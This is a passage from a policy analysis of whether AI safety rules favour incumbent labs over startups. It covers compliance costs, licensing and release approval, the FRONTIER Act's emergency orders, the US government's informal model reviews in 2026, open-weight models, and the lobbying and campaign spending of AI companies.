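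The same compliance bill would require a larger price increase from a small lab than from a large one. If OpenAI passed on an $8 million bill to its customers, it would have to raise prices by 0.02%, given its revenue of $40 billion. A startup that buys $1 million of access a year would pay $200 more. A lab with $300 million in revenue would have to raise prices by 2.7% to cover the same bill. The same startup would then pay that lab $27,000 more, and might switch to OpenAI.

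Contract terms could cost more. The RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, so the developer might require its customers to report problems within 24 hours, keep logs and explain how they use the model. If a customer spent 100 hours a year on this at $101 an hour, it would cost $10,100. That is 0.2% of a $5 million budget, but 2% of a three-person company's $500,000 budget. Nobody seems to have counted how many contracts contain such terms.

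Losing an open-weight model would cost an entrant the most. If a startup spends $300,000 a year running a free model on rented chips, and a commercial lab would charge $900,000 for similar service, switching would raise its costs by $600,000 a year, far more than any of the paperwork would. The startup could instead keep using the copy it had already downloaded, but it would fall behind as newer models came out.

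Whether this happens depends on the law. The version of the RAISE Act that Engine and the AI Alliance attacked would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and a developer that can't control a model after release would have reason to fear that. California's SB 53 requires disclosure but doesn't forbid any release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York has since moved its law closer to California's. The startups' fear was reasonable when they voiced it, but it applies much less to the current laws.

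Differences between states are also a smaller problem for frontier rules than the word "patchwork" suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have the same scope apart from a few qualifiers. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that their deadlines for reporting incidents differ. A developer can still meet both by reporting ordinary incidents within New York's 72 hours and urgent ones within California's 24.

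The patchwork is worse for startups that sell AI applications. The Fortune piece counts at least 145 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and describes a hiring tool that must satisfy separate rules in California, Colorado and New York City. Under those rules, a three-person company can face the same basic duties as a company with a thousand employees. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that some state proposals would burden even small developers with no ties to the state. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act would give the largest labs a single national standard for frontier safety, but it leaves the states' rules on uses of AI in place, so the company with the hiring tool would still have to comply with all three sets of rules.

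## Are licenses and release approvals harder on entrants than disclosure rules?

An entrant that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford the paperwork, but waiting for permission to sell the model could cost it much more. A company at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold spends about $333 million a year on AI development, or $0.9 million a day. If it has no other product and waits 30 days for approval, it spends $27 million in the meantime, about eleven times what a year of audits and paperwork might cost.

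The table ranks five instruments by how much control over entry they give the government. The last column shows what the same company would spend while waiting.

| Instrument | Before selling a model, the company must | Who can stop the model | Illustrative cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a report by the day of release | No one | None |
| Audit | Usually do nothing, because the audit comes later | No one directly | None |
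| Emergency suspension | Do nothing | An official who finds an urgent danger | $41 million for 45 days |
| Release approval | Pass a test | The approving body | $27 million for 30 days |
| License to train | Get permission to train, then usually pass a test | The licensing body, before the model exists | $109 million for 90 days before training and 30 before release |

These sums are probably too high for a well-run company, because its engineers could start on the next model during the wait. They also leave out lost sales, which are larger for an incumbent. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue of $40 billion by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost it about $330 million in sales. But OpenAI can rely on sales of its previous model, while an entrant has to ask its investors for more money.

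A delay that applies equally to everyone doesn't change who is ahead. Delays hurt an entrant's position mainly if its rivals are exempt, or if officials take longer to review companies they don't know, as Carpenter's model of drug approval predicts.

A license to train is the hardest on entrants because officials must decide before there is a model to test. They can judge only the company's plans, security and past conduct. An established lab has a record to show them, but an entrant may not, and it has to raise money from investors who don't know whether the government will let it train a model.

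Audits could also delay a release if the law required them beforehand and there were too few auditors. The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives guards against a shortage: very large developers would not need a licensed verifier until a year after the Commerce Department first licensed one able to take on a client. The bill would also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model until they filed a statement naming their main owners and paid a fee. Officials would have no power to reject the statement, as they could with a license application.

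### The case for approval

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new medicine. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, opens with this case because AI developers also choose their own tests. A disclosure rule would let the public read about a model's poor test results but wouldn't keep the model off the market.

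The proposal adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need authorization to train. It would submit details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities would grow, and proof of its safety and security measures. While the model trained under supervision, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to demonstrate each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for release.

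The system proposed in *Certified Safe* would protect small firms mainly through the compute threshold. The paper argues that few companies can afford to reach dangerous capabilities, so the regulator would have few models to approve. It also lists regulatory overhead as one of the main challenges and says agencies and companies should find ways to reduce it before an approval system begins.

An entrant that crossed the threshold would have to negotiate a list of requirements with officials who had probably already agreed on several such lists with the leading labs. If the regulator published those lists, the entrant could learn from them. But the proposal also calls for strict information security at the regulator, partly to protect competition, and too much secrecy would leave the entrant to negotiate without those examples.

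When the proposal came out, accidents on American commercial flights had killed only two people since 2010. But aircraft manufacturing is hard to enter. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners, and certifying a new one takes years. Designing one also costs billions of dollars, so certification can't be the only barrier.

### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. As training gets cheaper, a government has to watch more people to stop them from building unlicensed models. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market and that this is a safety risk, because if thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw affects them all. They preferred to strengthen society's defenses, for example by securing vulnerable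 software.

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in an essay published the same year. They warned that a rule may poorly match the harm it is meant to prevent, or can serve one goal at the expense of another, as when a license improves safety but reduces competition. They also saw a problem with disclosure, since regulators may lack the expertise to check what companies tell them.

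The feasibility argument is strongest against a permanent license for every model with a given capability. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $3 million in two years, and many people could afford it. The argument is weaker against a rule that covers only the newest models, because few companies can build them. Holding back a model that is good at hacking, even for a few months, might give software companies time to fix the flaws it would find.

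In 2026, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) made a related argument against White House vetting. It argued that standards that develop through practice can adapt, while a government license is more likely to become a lasting barrier that protects incumbents. That description of licensing fits the Civil Aeronautics Board, but not the safety certification that airlines also had to pass.

### Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals

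In June 2026, three years after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator modeled on the FAA. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable, subject to safeguards against political favoritism.

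Anthropic previously campaigned for disclosure laws. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a stricter law might have imposed pointless duties. He writes that requirements that matter very little could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance effort under a rigid list. He now thinks the evidence is good enough for a stricter law, chiefly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

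The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests, and is closer to an audit with a power of suspension than to release approval. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model as soon as it published the required safety documents. An independent evaluator would regularly review the developer's risk reports. If the developer skipped this review, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In one version, the agency could act only by suing.

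Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The framework's coverage test answers the simplest version of that charge well, because it would exempt a small startup even if its model were excellent. The framework applies only to companies that train models above 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

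OpenAI had made a weaker proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the evaluator in that proposal could not block a release.

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. That requirement is a form of release approval, and the proposal sets no time limit for the compulsory stage.

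A time limit on approvals matters to an entrant because the company then knows how long it might have to wait. The drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject an application. That proved too short to protect patients, and Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962.

Hassabis would exempt any model that scored below the frontier on a set of benchmarks, whoever built it. Tech Trenches' critical essay *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* points out that a startup would therefore lose its exemption once it caught up, and adds that the leading labs would help design the first tests.

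A fixed test score also becomes harder on small companies as algorithms improve, because they can reach it with less money. Under a compute threshold, better algorithms instead help a startup stay below the limit. Hassabis wants the body to keep raising the scores and to have independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Tech Trenches doubts that a body funded by the labs would raise them quickly.

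FINRA may have been lenient toward powerful firms, which would be corrosive capture. Its members paid it $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024. Andrew Tuch, a law professor whom Tech Trenches cites, found that it disciplined only 18 investment bankers between 2008 and 2013, none of them for advising on a public merger. This is not evidence that FINRA kept small brokers out.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

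The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model without prior approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover every frontier developer, including a lab without revenue that avoids most of the bill's other duties.

If time were short, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order could replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the current facts.

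A company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. Once the Secretary issued a final order, the company could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

A company could therefore lose 45 days before a court heard an ordinary complaint, and 135 days before the first renewal. The entrant that spends $333 million a year would spend $41 million over 45 days and $123 million over 135. An incumbent could keep selling its other models during that time.

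Suspensions should be rare, however, while an approval rule delays every covered release. If the Secretary suspended one release in fifty for 45 days, the average delay would be less than a day. The government also needs evidence to stop a model under the emergency power, which is a large advantage for an entrant because an approval rule would make the company produce evidence before it could sell its model. But officials relying on the emergency power may find a danger too late, especially if a model can do serious damage within hours of its release.

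### How the US government reviewed models in 2026

American labs faced something like release approval in 2026, although Congress had passed no law requiring it. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of frontier models. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public. On June 26 OpenAI limited the new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By July 8 the administration had reportedly cleared the model for wide release.

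*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes this sequence and argues that the program is voluntary in name only. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Altman called the process productive, but OpenAI had also said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", as RANE (2026) reported.

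About 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's limited release and its approval. A delay that long would cost the hypothetical entrant $11 million, which it could probably survive. The uncertainty might be worse, because on June 26 nobody outside the government could say whether the wait would last 12 days or six months.

The administration finished a written framework by August 1 but had still not published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation, asked the president to release it. Their letter warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies might "enable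 regulatory capture" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

Informal approval probably favors companies with access to officials more than a written rule would. A startup can prepare for a published test, or hire someone who has passed it before, but it has to ask the people who wrote a secret test how to prepare for it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft all sent representatives to the White House meeting on the framework in August.

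The administration also began deciding which companies could use the most advanced models before the public could, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished a CNBC report. A startup that sells security software would struggle against a rival that got the newest model a month earlier.

Yet Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, received the harshest treatment, while it was in a legal fight with the Defense Department. Under an informal system, a company's standing with officials matters more than its size. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions. An entrant with no revenue would find it hard to refuse them. Still, the known cases involve only the leading labs, so there is no record of how a small lab fares in these reviews.

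A written rule wasn't enough for the 79 airlines that applied to the Civil Aeronautics Board. An entrant also needs to know what the test is and how long it can take, and it needs to be able to go to court if officials ignore either. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction on that ground. Officials could still cite a different reason, such as an ordinary concern about exports.

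### Open-weight models

If a closed lab finds a problem after release, it can change the model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. An open-weight developer can't recall the copies on other people's computers. A regulator could approve a closed model provisionally and watch how people used it, but approval of an open-weight model is final, so a cautious regulator would take longer to grant it. While waiting, the developer couldn't safely share the weights with a few partners, because any of them might leak the file. It could sell access from its own servers first, but then it would need servers and customers like those of a closed lab.

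The FRONTIER Act also treats open weights differently in places. Publishing the weights of a model already on sale can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new report. An emergency order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If an independent startup had already fine-tuned a downloaded copy, the order would seem to apply to its model but perhaps not to the startup, which would therefore need legal advice.

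Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on models through an open-weight alliance, according to *White House convenes AI giants for a closed-door meeting* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language article in the business outlet Yicai. They argue that open models increase competition and help people defend against cyberattacks, and that restrictions would leave the market to a few closed labs. Tech Trenches reports that Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, argued against the EU's AI Act by warning that a heavy enough burden could kill the company, which then had about twenty people.

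The safety reply is that publishing weights releases the same file that security rules try to protect from thieves. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it makes little difference whether that person stole the weights or downloaded them. Hassabis writes that his framework could apply to both open and closed models. Tech Trenches is hostile to his plan but accepts that a dangerous model nobody can recall is a real problem with no clean solution.

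Open-weight developers can argue that one more model adds little danger if a similar one is already available. This defense would be hard to use under the FRONTIER Act, which disregards public information only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A Chinese model that gave the same dangerous advice would not count as such a source.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the White House chose to exempt open models from its reviews for now. The exemption spares small open-weight developers, but also Nvidia and Meta. A startup with a closed frontier model could face a 30-day review while one of the richest companies in the world released an open model without one. Dangerous open models, which most need checking before release, would also go unreviewed.

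Approval rules would also affect competition from China. Chinese open-weight models are now close to the Western frontier, according to Tech Trenches, and an American rule couldn't stop their developers from releasing them in other countries.

A rule that delayed only American open models would probably send some of their users to Chinese ones, which anyone could still download. The rule would then protect Chinese developers more than OpenAI or Anthropic. A rule that also kept Chinese models out of the American market would remove some of the closed labs' cheapest competitors. A government can enforce such a ban on federal contractors fairly easily, but not on everyone with an internet connection. If the ban worked and no American open model replaced the Chinese ones, a startup that now runs a free Chinese model might have to pay much more to use a commercial lab's model.

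## What have AI companies lobbied for?

Since 2024, AI companies have had to take sides on several American bills, and their positions are evidence of which kind of capture, if any, is at work. If it is classic capture, incumbents should be asking for strict rules and entrants should be resisting them, whereas corrosive capture would lead incumbents to ask for weak rules or none.

The table shows where six developers and one venture firm stood on five measures. The ban was a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Massachusetts bill would make the leading labs hire independent evaluators. "Reported" means the position comes from journalists rather than the company's own statement.

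| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Ban on state AI laws | Massachusetts bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, August 2024 | Requested changes, August 2025 | Had asked for preemption, March 2025 | Opposed, August 2026 | None known |
| Anthropic | Requested changes, July 2024; cautious support, August 2024 | Supported, September 2025 | Opposed, June 2025 | Supported, summer 2026 | None known; circulated its own draft, autumn 2026 |
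| Google | Opposed, 2024 | None known | Supported, June 2025 (reported) | Opposed, 2026 (reported) | None known |
| Meta | Opposed, 2024 | Praised it after signing, September 2025 | Supported, June 2025 (reported) | None known | None known |
| Microsoft | None known | None known | Supported, June 2025 (reported) | None known | None known |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it, August 2024 | None known | None known | None known | None known |
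| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, 2024 | Criticized, September 2025 | Supported, 2025 | None known | None known |

Some of these positions required little commitment. Musk's support for SB 1047 was a post on X, his social network, and Meta praised SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The FRONTIER Act column is nearly empty, although that bill would matter more than any of the others. The companies have probably told its sponsors privately what they think.

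### The largest companies mostly opposed strict rules

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that frontier safety was a job for the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. SB 1047 didn't require a license, so OpenAI was opposing a milder rule than Altman had proposed. The two positions are compatible, since Kwon wanted a national law. Still, if OpenAI had wanted strict rules to protect it from startups, it could have supported SB 1047.

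The labs that came closest to supporting the bill were newer and smaller. xAI was about a year old when Musk said that California should probably pass it. Anthropic had about 500 employees. In July 2024, it asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and to drop a planned state agency. A company trying to use precautionary rules to keep out competitors would be unlikely to ask for those changes. After Wiener amended the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

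Amodei later gave his own account in a post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in full translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that every large company intensely disliked SB 1047, and that Anthropic expected a veto unless at least one of them became neutral. He spent several weeks drafting alternative versions and talking to the other companies. By his account, the other companies nearly softened their opposition but decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also alleged that one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

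Entrants resisted SB 1047, as classic capture theory implies. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organized a letter against it from more than a hundred founders, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned for a veto. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill.

Supporters of the objection have a good reply to this. SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have spared most startups, so a selfish incumbent would oppose a rule like that but might still want a license that every developer needed. None of the five measures would create such a license, so the table can't show how the companies would respond to one. But most incumbents tried to defeat SB 1047, which makes it hard to argue that they were behind it.

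The large companies and the venture investors were on the same side again in 2025, in support of a ban on state AI rules. The House of Representatives passed the ban that May as part of a budget bill, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass it too. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to override state rules in exchange for a voluntary partnership between the labs and the federal government. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

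The ban on state safety laws came with no federal law to replace them. If safety rules protected big companies from startups, those companies would have had a reason to keep them. Google and Andreessen Horowitz both wanted the state laws removed, which fits corrosive capture much better. But a company can also sincerely object to following fifty different sets of rules.

OpenAI's request on SB 53 is the closest thing in the table to classic capture. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a federal agreement. A new lab would have had to persuade an agency to sign one, or sign the European code, which was open to any developer. This would have given OpenAI a small advantage, but most of the benefit would have come from having fewer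 separate duties, which was available to any lab that signed the code.

Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, found parts of SB 53 thoughtful but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In his post, Amodei replies to people who think Anthropic settled for a weak law. He says the company had earlier written a stronger draft, and that the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large company was neutral.

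### Anthropic's break with Google and OpenAI

Anthropic had far more money by the summer of 2026, when the Massachusetts Senate passed the evaluator requirement as part of an economic development bill. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that an outside organization would have to review the catastrophic risks of each leading lab's frontier models at least once every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. Illinois also requires an outside audit, but only once a year, and mainly to check whether a lab has followed its own safety guidelines.

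Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google sided with OpenAI. Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy at OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking apart and rebuilding the engine. He wanted other states to copy Illinois. OpenAI also warned that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks.

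The risk of delay and embarrassment explains OpenAI's resistance better than the cost of the reviews, which can hardly account for the split. If each review cost $1 million, near the middle of the published guesses for outside audits, three a year would cost $3 million, less than 0.01% of either OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. An evaluator that reports in public three times a year might describe a problem that customers and journalists would otherwise not hear about, and a lab might hold back a model to fix it first.

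Anthropic might want to burden its rivals. Given its reputation for safety, it might gain more from bad findings about OpenAI than it would lose from the reviews. But those rivals would be other incumbents, because the bill is aimed at the leading labs. It would do little to stop a startup from entering the market.

Amodei's own explanation is that state laws prepare the way for stronger ones. He wrote that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic worked on stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he said the company played a key part in the Illinois law. OpenAI's preference for Illinois suggests the opposite strategy, in which states settle on a standard the company can accept.

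This is why support for a bill is hard to interpret. Suppose a mild law would cost a lab $2 million a year and a strict one $10 million. If the lab thinks the strict law has a 30% chance of passing, and that otherwise there will be no law, it expects to pay $3 million a year. It should support the mild law if doing so would rule out the strict one, even though it would prefer no law. A table like the one above would list that lab as a supporter of regulation.

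The Massachusetts requirement may never take effect. The state House passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2 without any AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30, and the bill dies if they don't finish by January 5.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

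On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Many AI safety advocates were furious because they thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

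| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order, which the company can contest | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Outside evaluators | The government licenses those that judge the very largest developers | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Changing the standards | A new official sets minimum requirements for safety plans | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
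| State frontier safety laws | Preempted | Preempted, and states also can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to meet the casualty or damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and that the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

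*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." A ban on paying evaluators based on their findings wouldn't prevent this, because a lab that disliked one evaluator's report could hire another the following year. Licensing evaluators would help if the licensing body were willing to revoke the licenses of lenient ones.

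The rules for the court also favored the labs. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of not issuing the order. He thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law.

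Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research, and he thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act in those areas. So the draft was more than a list of things Anthropic wanted to avoid.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics that weekend. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of his reply. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's public framework would look like as legislation, and that the draft left out some ideas that were too new to put into legal language. He said the casualty and damage figures came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for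 evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

He defended the use of courts. He argued that the power to stop a model is substantial, and that the law should guard against its abuse while letting a judge act quickly in an emergency, as judges can over dangers at work. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that workplace accidents are ordinary risks, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He also noted that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the company. Whether an order can be issued without notice may matter more than whether an official or a judge makes the decision. If a judge could suspend a model within hours and hear the company's arguments afterwards, the two bills would be much more similar than they appear.

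Amodei returned to this question in his December post, writing that in his experience an agency with unlimited power to block models may never develop a rigorous process and can become more lenient as a result. An agency that must justify itself in court, he wrote, has to do the work properly. This is plausible, but he gave no example. The drug regulator is a counterexample, since it can refuse a medicine without suing anyone and has a very detailed process.

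Anthropic's CEO took responsibility for two mistakes. He wrote that the company shouldn't have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He hadn't read the draft because he didn't regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been one, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he published new principles for legislation on November 30, a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. They include compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods before a lab uses a new model to speed up its own research.

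The draft is poor evidence of classic capture. It would not have required a license to train or release a model, and the framework Anthropic based it on exempts small companies. Even if the draft's compute threshold came to cover most of Silicon Valley, as Sacks predicted, a rule with lenient evaluators and a blocking power that is hard to use wouldn't keep many companies out.

The terms look more like an attempt at corrosive capture, because one of the richest AI companies gave legislators a text with weaker enforcement than the bill they already had. But capture also requires the policy to harm the public, and Anthropic's reason to fear arbitrary officials was one other people might share. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw its best models. Hashim himself read the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. The lobbying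 also failed, as Trahan's November update to the FRONTIER Act came after the leak and Congress hasn't adopted Anthropic's text.

### Public positions and private requests

The leak is a rare chance to compare what a lab asked for in private with what it had said in public. Amodei insists there was no difference. He is largely right about blocking models, since one version of the June framework had already required the government to sue.

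The draft differed from Anthropic's stated position on preemption. On June 10, the company told Congress not to override state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, as Sunil reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluators and incident reporting in return for a federal law that most of the company's usual allies considered weak. Cimino effectively conceded the difference when he promised to bring the text closer to the framework. The difference could have been due to carelessness, as Amodei maintains, or it could have been a bargaining offer to the members of Congress, mentioned in Cimino's reply, who won't pass any safety law without preemption.

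Anthropic's draft reached Politico, but no similar leak shows what OpenAI, Google or Meta have asked for in private on these five measures. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is the least consistent of the four.

Amodei wrote that for every newspaper article he published, he did many similar things out of public view. Presumably other chief executives do too. A company can also stay quiet and leave the arguing to a trade association such as TechNet, which opposed SB 1047 and whose members include Google and Meta. Companies listed in the table as "none known", as Microsoft is in most of its row, may therefore hold firm positions that aren't public.

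### Lobbying and election spending

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending to Congress every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and slightly more than $3 million for the same years. Both companies increased their spending about elevenfold in two years. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, though that also covered subjects such as privacy and children's safety. The totals for 2026 aren't due until January.

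The reports list the bills that lobbyists discussed, but companies don't have to state which side they took, so two companies that spent the same amount on the same bill could have been asking for opposite things. The spending totals also leave out campaigns in state capitals, where most of the fights over AI safety laws have taken place.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025. It said it raised $125 million that year. Its largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The AI search startup Perplexity was also an early supporter. The group wants a single national framework for AI and opposes candidates who favor strict state rules.

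Brockman gave his own money, so his donations aren't an official position of OpenAI. But the president of a leading incumbent still backed the same campaign for lighter rules as a startup and Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent investor in startups. That doesn't fit the theory of classic capture well. Andreessen Horowitz also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, so it doesn't represent only the interests of entrants.

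On the other side, two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action to support candidates who want AI safety rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group in February 2026, and its reported total giving has since reached $40 million, about thirteen times what it reported for federal lobbying in 2025. Public First Action is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so the public knows about the money mainly from Anthropic's announcement and from journalists.

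Anthropic's $40 million is the most suspicious item in the record for anyone looking for Yandle's bootlegger, because a company with some of the highest revenue in the industry is paying to elect people who will regulate it. The suspicion would be stronger if those candidates wanted licenses for startups, but the laws Anthropic has supported put their main duties on companies like Anthropic. Amodei describes the spending as a defense against Leading the Future, which had announced far more money before Anthropic gave anything.

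Meta has built its own super PACs for state elections and planned to spend $65 million on them in 2026. Smaller sums can also matter in state politics. Beale (2026) reports in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that Anthropic's employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while legislators were considering the evaluator requirement. These were personal donations, and they don't show that the company asked anyone to give.

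Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in Congress with support from groups linked to Public First Action. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The race was crowded and voters had many other reasons to choose someone else, so the result doesn't prove that the advertising defeated him. A legislator in another state might still decide not to introduce an AI safety bill for fear of a multimillion-dollar campaign against them, and lobbying reports would not show that decision.

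## Has industry influence made AI rules stricter or weaker?

Lobbying positions and donations show what companies wanted from legislators. Judging whether companies have captured AI policy also requires knowing what they got and whether it harmed the public.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should:

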